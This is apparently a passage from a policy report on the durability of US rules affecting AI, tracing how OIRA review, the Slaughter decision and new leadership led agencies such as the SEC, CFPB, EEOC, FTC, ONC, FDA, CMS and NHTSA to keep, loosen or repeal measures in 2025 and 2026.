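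Guidance, proposed rules and enforcement of existing rules lose the most protection, because a new majority can end them almost at once. A final rule loses less, because the new majority still has to go through a full repeal. If the commission would have changed hands within months anyway, the rule's life is only slightly shorter. The law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) predicts sharper shifts in enforcement and less continuity between administrations, which fits this distinction.

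Commissions also lose their internal opposition when Presidents routinely dismiss commissioners from the minority party. Those commissioners could publish dissents that pointed out gaps in the majority's reasoning, and opponents of the decision could use the dissents in court. Without them, a poorly reasoned repeal may face less criticism. The effect on durability is probably small because outside groups can make the same arguments, though they don't see the internal drafts.

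DLA Piper warns that dismissals could also leave some agencies without the minimum number of members they need to act. A commission without a quorum can't issue or repeal rules, so its existing rules would remain in place, although its staff may enforce them less vigorously.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require a quorum, or more than a simple majority of votes, before a commission acts. On a commission split three to two, requiring four votes would give the minority party a veto. The law would have to specify four votes rather than four-fifths of the members in office. Otherwise, the President could get around it by dismissing the minority members and leaving their seats empty. Such a law would make an AI safety rule harder to repeal, but equally hard to adopt. The President could also veto the bill.

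### Would a future President give up the power?

A president can revoke Order 14215 as easily as any other executive order. Those who expect it to last point out that Clinton kept the core of Reagan's review system. Voters credit or blame presidents for what agencies do, so presidents of either party want to oversee them. Stuart Shapiro, a professor of public policy at Rutgers University, drew on the Clinton precedent in The Regulatory Review's *Which of Trump's Regulatory Reforms Are Likely to Last?*. He predicted in 2019 that later administrations would keep OIRA's new oversight of independent agencies and of tax rules, but would drop the limit on new regulations.

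Biden's record only partly supports this. He dropped the limit, which Trump later restored in a stricter form, but in 2023 the Treasury and OMB agreed to end OIRA's review of tax rules. Biden also left the commissions exempt for four years, even though the Justice Department's opinion was available and Revesz ran OIRA for half of that time. Reagan and Clinton had also declined the power to review the commissions, and the theory that Presidents always want more control does not explain why all three did so.

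One explanation is that extending review used to mean a fight with Congress and probably a lawsuit, and a commission could have embarrassed the White House by refusing to cooperate. *Slaughter* has removed most of those obstacles. It has also made exempting commissions less useful to a President, who can't convincingly blame an unpopular SEC rule on the commission's independence when he or she can dismiss its members at any time. A future President therefore seems more likely to keep review than to end it, perhaps with a lighter version for financial regulators or a higher cost threshold.

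A President who exempted the commissions from review could not restore their old independence. The next President could reinstate review on the first day in office, and Congress can no longer pass a statute protecting most commissioners from dismissal. Restoring that protection would take a constitutional amendment or a different Supreme Court majority. Congress could take back some of the commissions' powers, but as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter*, it would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

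## What has become of AI rules at financial and consumer regulators?

Of ten measures that affect AI in finance, consumer protection and hiring, three are in force unchanged in December 2026, and all three are final rules. Regulators have dropped five others and replaced one with a looser version. The tenth, a set of hiring guidelines from 1978, remains in force while two agencies' drafts to rescind it wait at OIRA. OIRA's review can't explain most of these outcomes, because most of the measures date from before these regulators had to send their drafts to OIRA.

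In the table, EEOC stands for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination. Regulation B is the CFPB's rule against discrimination in lending. The third column refers to the original measure, not its repeal.

| Measure | Legal form | Did OIRA review it? | What it asked for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rules on predictive analytics (2023) | Proposed rule | No | Brokers and advisers must not use AI to steer investors against their own interests | Withdrawn, June 2025 |
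| Automated home valuations (2024) | Final rule of six agencies | No | Mortgage lenders must have quality controls for valuation software | In force since October 2025 |
| Bank model risk guidance (2011) | Joint guidance | No | Banks should document, test and monitor their models | Replaced, April 2026 |
| CFPB circulars on AI credit denials (2022, 2023) | Guidance | No | Lenders must give specific and accurate reasons, however complex the model | Withdrawn, May 2025 |
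| "Effects test" in Regulation B | Part of a final rule | No | Lenders must justify practices with unequal effects, even unintended ones | Removed, July 2026 |
| FTC impersonation rule (2024) | Final rule | No | Nobody may pose as a business or a government agency | In force since April 2024 |
| FTC fake reviews rule (2024) | Final rule | No | Nobody may write, buy or sell fake reviews | In force since October 2024 |
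| FTC order against Rytr (2024) | Settlement of one case | No | Rytr must not sell a tool for writing reviews | Set aside, December 2025 |
| EEOC documents on AI in hiring (2022, 2023) | Guidance | Probably not | Employers should check AI tools for discrimination | Removed, January 2025 |
| Uniform Guidelines on employee selection (1978) | Joint guidance | No | Employers must validate hiring tests that screen out one group more than another | In force, with drafts to rescind it at OIRA |

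### Brokers, home values and bank models

A trading app can learn which alerts make its customers trade most, and more trading may earn the app money whether or not the customers profit. In July 2023 the SEC voted three to two to propose rules for brokers and investment advisers that use AI or other predictive technology with investors. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the SEC aimed to stop firms from using the technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firms and harm the investors.

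The commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. The SEC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025) says the commission does not intend to finish any of them and would publish a new proposal if it returned to one of the subjects. A future SEC that wanted the 2023 rules would therefore have to start again, and this time the draft would normally go through OIRA review twice.

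The rule on home valuations has fared better. Mortgage lenders often use software to estimate what a house is worth. A family may lose a loan if the estimate is too low, and the lender may not recover its money if it is too high. After the financial crisis, Congress told regulators in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to set quality standards for this software. Six agencies issued a joint rule in July 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to help ensure credibility and integrity* (2024).

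Lenders must now have controls that ensure confidence in the estimates from automated valuation models, prevent data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest and include random testing. The statute sets these four standards, and the agencies added a fifth on discrimination, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Final Rule on Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*. The Federal Housing Finance Agency's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) gives the rule's effective date as October 1, 2025. The new administration had more than eight months to postpone the rule but let it take effect.

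Timing may have helped, because the Federal Register published the rule on August 7, 2024, nine days before the cutoff after which the next Congress could easily cancel it. The agencies had taken 14 years to issue it even though none of them had to send drafts to OIRA, so a rule can take a very long time without centralized review. The discrimination standard is probably the most vulnerable part now, because the agencies could remove it and still meet Congress's requirements.

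Banks use models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance asking banks to document their models, have independent staff test them and keep checking the results. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. Its definition of a model was broad, so it applied to machine learning as soon as banks started using the technology. The guidance remained in effect through three changes of party in the White House.

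On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced their model risk management guidance. They also rescinded a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine learning but expressly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applications but may not cover an AI agent that handles the same applications.

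The 2011 guidance was not binding either, but a bank that ignored it could expect criticism from its examiners. The FDIC now says that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). This assurance probably matters more than any change in the advice. Examiners can presumably still object if a bad model makes a bank unsafe, but they would have to rely on general banking law.

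By April 2026 the banking agencies had been under OIRA's authority for a year, so they would have had to submit the new guidance if it counted as significant.

### Explaining a refusal of credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons. This can be difficult with machine learning, since a model may combine hundreds of factors in ways the lender can't follow. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use a model for a credit decision if the model is too complex for the lender to tell which factors led to a refusal.

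Some lenders use a second program to estimate why their credit model refused an applicant. The circular warned that lenders must be able to check these estimates for accuracy, which may be impossible with the most opaque models. A second circular, from 2023, said that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample refusal form if the model relied on something else.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, in a notice that covered 67 documents. The 67 also included a 2024 circular on the algorithmic scores that employers buy to assess workers. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three reasons. The bureau wanted to keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement, and it saw little reason for anyone to have relied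 on documents that were not binding. Many of the documents misinterpreted the law, according to the notice, but it includes no specific objection to the circulars on credit denials.

The lender's basic duty remains after the withdrawal because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the actual reason for a refusal, even one as odd as the age of the applicant's car. Applicants can still sue, but the CFPB is no longer likely to act for them, because it also promised to give low priority to cases against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. This matters because applicants who receive a false reason have no easy way to find out.

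### Unintended discrimination in lending and hiring

A lender can discriminate without meaning to. Even if its model is never given an applicant's race, the model may learn to use something closely related, such as the neighborhood. Disparate-impact law makes a company justify a practice that harms a protected group more than others. It is probably the most important legal protection against biased AI, because nobody has to prove that a model's developers intended to discriminate.

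In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as they could. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the "effects test", its version of the doctrine, from Regulation B. It issued the final rule in April 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency adopted the proposal largely as written. The rule, which took effect on July 21, also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special loan programs for disadvantaged groups.

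The CFPB reasoned that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" traits such as race and sex, and that this wording does not cover an action's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the change severely weakens the bureau's fair lending enforcement. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 allows such claims.

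The CFPB took just over five months to go from proposal to final rule when it removed the effects test, which had been part of the regulation for decades. Revesz's timetable for new rules allowed at least a year for this step. The CFPB has a single director, so it did not have to negotiate a majority, and deleting text takes less work than designing a requirement. An agency that makes repeal a priority can repeal even a final rule quickly.

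Federal law on hiring has changed in the same direction, though more slowly. The EEOC published two documents on hiring software, one in May 2022 about applicants with disabilities and one in May 2023 about race, sex and other protected traits. According to Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), the second advised employers to check whether an AI tool put any protected group at a disadvantage. The EEOC took its AI documents off its website on January 27, 2025, a week after Trump's inauguration, according to Cullen's *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (2025). In March 2026 the National Law Review found the links still dead.

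The law professor Pauline Kim told TechTarget that the documents had only explained how existing law applied to algorithms, so removing them did not change the law. The EEOC could have done little more about race and sex discrimination, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers both, lets it make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting (EEOC, 2026). It would need new powers from Congress to require tests of hiring software under Title VII. It does have full rulemaking power for disability and age discrimination.

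The Uniform Guidelines are much older and carry more weight. The EEOC, the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission, which then managed federal hiring, adopted them in 1978. They do not mention AI, but they apply to any method of selecting workers. Suppose a program that screens résumés accepts 30% of men and 20% of women. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, and the guidelines generally treat anything below four-fifths as a warning sign. The employer would then need a validation study to show that the program selects people who can do the job.

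In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the guidelines are unlawful. The office argued that they push employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits. On its reading, an employer need only show that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose, and most tests should be presumed to do so. Makers of hiring software would find that standard far easier to meet than a validation study.

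The opinion binds federal officials but not courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so employers can still lose such cases, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns. But workers will mostly have to bring these cases themselves. The EEOC told its field offices in September 2025 to close disparate-impact investigations, and it has cut many of the statisticians and economists who could show that an algorithm was biased, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

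The administration considers the guidelines unconstitutional but, almost two years into its term, has not finished rescinding them. Agencies are dropping them one at a time. The Office of Personnel Management, which took over from the Civil Service Commission, removed them from its own rules on July 31, 2026 and asked for comments afterward. On October 16, OIRA received drafts from the EEOC and the Justice Department to rescind the guidelines. Both were still under review on December 4, 49 days later. The ordinary 90-day limit runs until January 14, 2027, but the review has already taken much longer than the 14 or 28 days the White House promised for many deregulatory actions.

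OIRA accounts for less than two months of that delay. The EEOC lacked a quorum for much of 2025 because Trump had dismissed two Democratic commissioners, according to *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* in Today's General Counsel. The EEOC's web pages on AI were only staff advice, so it could take them down within days without a vote.

The paperwork statute does not list the EEOC among the independent regulators, so, unlike them, it had to send OIRA its significant rules long before 2025. It probably never sent OIRA its AI documents, because agencies did not usually submit technical advice of this kind.

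### Fake reviews and the software that writes them

In 2024 the FTC finished two consumer protection rules that cover uses of AI but aren't limited to them. The impersonation rule lets the commission seek penalties from anyone who poses as a business or a government agency, whether by letter or with a cloned voice. The fake reviews rule forbids reviews attributed to people who don't exist or never used the product, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. All five commissioners, from both parties, voted for the reviews rule.

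Both rules have survived, although the fake reviews rule came out on August 22, 2024, late enough that the new Congress could have cancelled it. The FTC has continued to use the fake reviews rule. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) reports that the commission sent companies letters stressing that they must comply. A 1975 statute gives these rules some extra protection by requiring the FTC to follow the same demanding procedure to repeal a consumer protection rule as to adopt one, including a chance for an informal hearing.

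The FTC did not finish a proposed extension of its impersonation rule before Biden left office. The February 2024 proposal would have covered the impersonation of private individuals. It would also have made companies liable if they supplied an AI tool that they knew, or had reason to know, people were using for such fraud.

The FTC had already tried once to hold the maker of an AI tool responsible. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant, which had a feature for generating reviews and testimonials. The FTC's 2024 complaint alleged that the feature invented details and that some customers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and the order barred it from selling any service for writing reviews. Two of the five commissioners voted against the case, including Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump later made chair.

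On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only two commissioners, set the order aside after about a year. FTC orders of this kind normally last twenty years. The FTC concluded that the original complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The head of its consumer protection bureau argued that the law does not allow the commission to condemn a technology merely because somebody might misuse it.

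The distinction has some merit, because a writing tool also has honest uses and the FTC can pursue those who publish fake reviews. But it would be an awkward precedent for AI safety, because rules for the most capable models mostly put duties on developers based on how other people might use them. Regulators may not be able to wait for misuse when the harm is a cyberattack or a bioweapon.

The White House used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to direct the FTC to review all its past orders and try to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr decision as the first result. OIRA played no part in that decision, since it does not review orders in individual cases.

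### What the survivors have in common

This table groups the ten measures in four ways. "Did not survive" includes the bank guidance that the agencies replaced and the hiring guidelines they are trying to rescind.

| Type of measure | Survived unchanged | Did not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Final rule | 3 | 1 |
| Proposal, guidance or order | 0 | 6 |
| Written for AI or other algorithms | 1 | 4 |
| Written in general terms | 2 | 3 |
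| Issued jointly | 1 | 2 |
| Issued by one agency | 2 | 5 |
| Required by statute | 1 | 0 |
| Left to the agency's discretion | 2 | 7 |

The measures that survived differ most clearly from the others in legal form, since all three are final rules. If form made no difference and each measure's fate were independent of the others, that would happen only about one time in thirty. But the fates were not independent. The effects test, the EEOC's AI documents and the Uniform Guidelines all fell, or are falling, because one administration rejects disparate impact, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

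General wording seems to help measures survive, though its effect is hard to separate from that of legal form. Four of the five measures written for AI or other algorithms were proposals, guidance or an order, which are easy to drop whatever they cover. The fifth, the home valuation rule, applies only to software but is a final rule, and it has survived. That suggests form matters more than wording, but it is only one case. General wording can also cover technology nobody foresaw, as the 2011 bank guidance did.

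Joint measures have lasted longer than most of the others. The bank guidance lasted 15 years, and the hiring guidelines have been in place for 48. A joint measure disappears completely only after every partner acts, which takes time. This protection is probably weaker now that the White House can direct most of the partners at once. The three banking agencies replaced their guidance on the same day.

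Only the home valuation rule was required by statute, so the table shows almost nothing about how much a mandate helps. Even with a mandate, a rule's content is not protected. In spring 2026, for example, the CFPB also amended its rule on small business lending data, another rule Congress had ordered it to write.

Political agreement could explain some of the pattern as well as legal form could. The fake reviews rule passed 5–0, while the SEC's proposal and the Rytr case each passed 3–2, with Republicans opposed. A measure that the minority accepts is more likely to become a final rule and to survive when that minority takes power.

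The ten cases also show little about OIRA's influence. It reviewed none of the three measures that survived and probably none of those that didn't. It could have influenced some of the repeals. The Federal Register lists the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which removed the effects test, as significant, so OIRA should have reviewed it. OIRA is now reviewing the drafts to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. In both cases the President had already ordered the policy change, which left OIRA little to decide except timing and wording.

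## What has become of AI rules at health and road safety regulators?

Health and road safety regulators have loosened or dropped most of the AI requirements they wrote or proposed before Trump returned to office. The most detailed of these, a 2024 rule that makes developers of hospital software disclose facts about their predictive tools, ends on December 28, 2026. The public evidence points more to new leadership and White House policy as the cause of these changes than to OIRA's review, although OIRA has long had authority over the departments involved.

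| Measure | Legal form | Did OIRA review it? | What happened | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure for hospital AI, HTI-1 (2024) | Final rule | Yes | Narrowed before it became final, then repealed in October 2026 | Comments, then White House policy |
| FDA guidance on planned algorithm updates (2024) | Guidance | Unclear | Reissued in 2025 | Congress had authorized it |
| FDA guidance on decision-support software (2022) | Guidance | Unclear | Loosened in January 2026 | New leadership |
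| AI in private Medicare plans (2024) | Proposed rule | Yes | Dropped in April 2025 | New leadership |
| Crash reports for automated vehicles (2021) | Order to companies | Only as paperwork | Loosened in June 2025 | New leadership |
| AV STEP (January 2025) | Proposed rule | Probably | Unfinished at the end of 2025 | New leadership |

To trace the source of a change, a researcher needs four texts: the draft proposal sent to OIRA, the published proposal, the draft final rule sent to OIRA, and the published final rule. A difference between a draft and its published version arose during OIRA's review, though another department may have asked for it. A difference between the published proposal and the draft final rule arose at the agency, usually because of comments or new leadership. Most accounts of AI rules compare only the two published texts, so they can't show whether a change arose at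 the agency or during OIRA's review.

### A label for hospital algorithms

Hospital records software often includes tools that predict which patients will develop sepsis or return soon after discharge. In April 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, proposed that developers seeking federal certification for their software disclose how such tools work. It published the final rule, known as HTI-1, in January 2024. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

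Before HTI-1, developers had to disclose only four basic facts about a decision-support tool: its source citation, developer, funder and release dates (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). HTI-1 requires 31 facts about a predictive tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the patients it suits, its known risks, the data it was trained on, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

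A label might have exposed a well-known failure in a tool that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2019 study of the tool in its comment on the later repeal. The tool treated past spending as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, so the tool underestimated how sick they were. Hospital staff who read a good label could have noticed the problem, but only if one of them understood why spending is a poor measure of need.

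ONC's 2023 proposal would have covered any predictive tool that certified software enabled or connected to, including other companies' tools, but the final rule covers only those that the records developer supplies as part of its own product. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that another company's tool is exempt even if it uses data from the certified software and shows its results there. Two hospitals could therefore run equally risky sepsis models and only one model would have a label, depending on who sold them.

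The definition of a predictive tool stayed broad. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the definition does not depend on a tool's risk or intended use, so it covers programs that predict missed appointments as well as those that predict sepsis. Records vendors still thought the deadline at the end of 2024 was too early. Their trade association acknowledged in Electronic Health Reporter that ONC had narrowed the rule, but argued that many of the deadlines left too little time to build and test the changes.

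Comments are the most likely reason for the narrower coverage, because a records vendor can't easily describe a model that somebody else built. But OIRA also reviewed the final rule, and its staff or another department could have asked for the same change. If the draft ONC sent to OIRA already covered only the developer's own tools, the change came before OIRA's formal review. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of that draft with the final rule.

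### How ONC removed the label

The disclosure duty took effect on January 1, 2025, less than three weeks before Trump's inauguration. Congress could not easily cancel HTI-1, because ONC had published it seven months before the Congressional Review Act cutoff. ONC had to go through a full repeal, and proposed one, known as HTI-5, in December 2025. The proposal covered much more than AI, and the final rule of October 2026 was a good deal milder in most respects:

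| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification criteria removed | 34 | 14 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria left alone | 19 | 39 |
| AI label | Removed | Removed |

*HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final HTI-5 rule as significantly scaled back. But *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC removed the AI label completely, along with the duty to manage the risks of AI tools.

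Comments seem to have influenced the parts of the rule that mattered to vendors. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations and dropped some proposals that had concerned the association. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the comments on the label opposed removing it, but ONC did so anyway. Agencies don't have to count comments as votes, and the association did not say which changes it meant. Still, this suggests that ONC had more room to compromise on technical criteria than on AI.

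The proposal gave four reasons for removing the label, which the California Department of Justice sets out and disputes:

- Clinicians lack the time or training to use the information, and there was no public evidence that a single one had opened it.
- The expected savings and benefits had not appeared.
- Other technology companies in health care did not have to provide labels, so oversight was inconsistent.
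- Removal would reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation.

The first reason is weak because the labels had existed for less than a year. The labels were also not meant only for bedside clinicians. When ONC finalized HTI-1, Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to make the information available to "a limited set of identified users". Some commenters on the repeal argued that the real readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams.

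There is some evidence that hospitals want this information. California's inquiry, which began in 2022, found that hospitals generally could not see how vendors' models worked and relied on the vendors' assurances. The state also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents called transparency important, though this doesn't show that anybody used the federal labels. The coalition had introduced its own version of the labels at 36 health systems, which is better evidence of demand, but these hospitals may be unusually careful.

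ONC's third reason is stronger, and ONC had partly created the problem. It exempted other companies' tools in 2024, which made the rule easier for records vendors to accept but also less even. The new leadership could then cite that unevenness as a reason for repeal. Softening a rule during rulemaking therefore doesn't always help it last. However, a broader HTI-1 might have provoked a lawsuit, and ONC's certification program gave it no direct power over companies that sold only uncertified tools.

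White House policy clearly shaped the repeal. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ties its changes directly to the ten-for-one order. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the proposal also cited the White House's deregulatory approach to AI. California replied that an executive order doesn't relieve an agency of its duty to explain itself, and cited recent court decisions that support this. If somebody sues over HTI-5, the result may depend on how well ONC answered the hospitals' arguments.

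ONC estimates that the rule as a whole will save $108.1 million a year, or $1.55 billion if the savings last forever. The ten-for-one accounts leave out what hospitals lose when they can no longer look up how a model was tested.

Comments can't explain the removal of the label, since ONC had already proposed removing it before they came in. It is unclear whether ONC's leaders or the White House had the idea. If the draft that ONC sent to OIRA in 2025 kept the label, somebody asked for its removal during review. Otherwise, the decision came earlier, perhaps in informal talks that left no record.

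OIRA's review does not seem to have sped up the repeal. WEDI (2026), an association for electronic health data, reported in August that OMB was reviewing the final rule and that the government aimed to publish it that month. The rule came out more than two months later. Either OIRA took longer than the 28 days the White House had promised for many deregulatory actions, or the rule was delayed elsewhere.

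GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on HTI-5, confirms the effective date of December 28, so the label will have lasted just under two years. ONC took about nine months to finalize HTI-1 after proposing it and ten months to finalize the repeal. The EEOC's web pages on AI in hiring disappeared a week after the inauguration. The full rulemaking procedure delayed the label's removal by almost two years but did not prevent it.

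A later administration that wanted to restore the label would need another full rulemaking and would have to give developers time to comply. In the meantime, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their contracts. Large hospital systems can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever its vendor offers.

### Medical devices

ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care. But the FDA does not review most of the tools that HTI-1 covered. A 2016 statute exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, mainly where a clinician can check the basis for its advice. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read this exemption narrowly and treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device.

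In January 2026, the FDA replaced that guidance with a looser version. The agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives only one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions. ONC completed its repeal nine months later. Each agency can defend its own change, but together the changes leave some tools with neither a federal label nor a federal safety review. Hospitals must still try to avoid using discriminatory tools, but they will have less information to help them do so.

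The FDA's guidance on planned updates has done better. Normally, a manufacturer may need new permission each time it significantly changes a medical algorithm. A company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans, for example, might want to retrain it every year. The company can now submit a plan that describes the future changes, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again.

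Congress authorized these plans in December 2022. The FDA published draft guidance for machine learning in April 2023, then broadened it to AI in general in the final version of December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025 under new leadership. The plans are a safety measure that also saves companies time, so it is not surprising that the guidance survived. The authorization from Congress also helps, because the FDA could withdraw the guidance but not manufacturers' right to use the plans.

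The FDA published a third document, draft guidance on managing an AI device throughout its life, on January 7, 2025, two weeks before the inauguration. The draft recommended that manufacturers explain their training data, test for bias and monitor performance after sale, and it included a sample label much like ONC's. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. Nobody knows yet how the final version will differ, but researchers will be able to compare it with the draft.

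It is hard to tell what part OIRA played here, because before 2025 agencies did not usually send it technical advice. FDA guidance can spend months at OIRA. OIRA's list for July 19, 2026 includes an FDA enforcement policy on cannabidiol products, which had been waiting for 128 days, and draft guidance on cadmium in baby food. A public record of the review and the draft the FDA submitted would show whether the FDA or the White House wrote the looser policy in the 2026 decision-support guidance. Without them, the simplest explanation is new leadership at the FDA.

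### AI decisions in Medicare

More than half of people in Medicare get their coverage from private plans, some of which use algorithms to help decide what care to pay for. In 2023 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, issued a rule that requires plans to consider each patient's circumstances. In guidance the next year, CMS explained that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing home care, but can't stop paying based on that prediction alone.

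In November 2024 CMS proposed an additional AI provision as part of the large annual rule that sets terms for private plans. It would have required plans to ensure equitable access to care whether a person or an automated system made the decision. In April 2025, less than three months after the inauguration, CMS issued the final rule without the AI provision but left open the possibility of regulating AI later.

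New leadership is the most likely reason the final rule left out the AI provision. CMS also dropped a proposed requirement for plans to analyze how their approval policies affected health equity, which suggests that the administration objected to the equity goal at least as much as to regulating AI. But the comment period had closed only in late January, so the new officials also had recent objections from insurers. The draft final rule that CMS sent to OIRA would show whether CMS removed the AI provision before submitting the draft or someone removed it during OIRA's review.

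The older duty to consider each patient individually came from a final rule, so it did not depend on this proposal. The rule is written in general terms and still applies to AI, although it does not mention AI.

Medicare has since begun to use AI in its own decisions. In a six-state pilot, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. The companies keep part of the savings from denials. Nonalgorithmic summarizes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained in a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38).

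CMS sent demands for compliance to four of the six companies in the first three months. The terms of the pilot allowed this without a new rule on AI or a review by OIRA. Supervising AI this way is quick, but it works only where the government is the customer. The public also learned about the problems only because somebody sued for the records.

### Automated driving

In June 2021 the road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which drive without human supervision under certain conditions, and the common driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person watches the road. Companies have to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA amended the order in 2023 but kept the one-day deadline for serious crashes. The amendment of 2025 made larger changes:

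| | Original order, 2021 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious crash | One day | Five days |
| Driver-assistance crash in which a vehicle needed towing but nothing more serious happened | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Minor crash of an automated vehicle | Monthly report, however small the damage | Monthly report if property damage exceeds $1,000 |

A crash is serious if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For these crashes, the longer reporting deadline is a modest loss. The four extra days could matter if NHTSA wants to examine a vehicle before anyone repairs it, but they also give companies time to file more accurate reports. The change in which crashes companies must report matters more for research, because minor crashes can reveal a fault before it kills anybody and the numbers from before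 and after June 2025 are not directly comparable.

This change is easier to trace than the others. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced it in April 2025 as part of a new automated vehicle policy aimed at removing unnecessary regulatory barriers. NHTSA did not seek public comments first, so they can't explain the change. Companies may still have had influence. In December 2024, Reuters reported that Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the reporting requirement, a rule Tesla opposed. Tesla had filed far more driver-assistance reports than any other company, partly because its cars send crash data back automatically. The administration kept the order, so those who wanted it scrapped got only part of what they asked for.

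NHTSA issued the order under its power to demand information from companies, so OIRA did not review it as a regulation. But the 1980 paperwork law requires agencies to get OIRA's approval before they collect the same information from ten or more people or companies. Each approval lasts at most three years, so OIRA regularly gets a chance to question the reports. Any changes it requested in 2025 might appear in its paperwork file, NHTSA's earlier drafts, or NHTSA's correspondence with carmakers.

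The order took effect within weeks, while the cyber incident rule is still unfinished after more than four years. NHTSA could loosen the order just as quickly. Such an order suits a new technology because officials can start collecting data at once and adjust the thresholds as they learn, but it also leaves those thresholds to whoever runs the agency.

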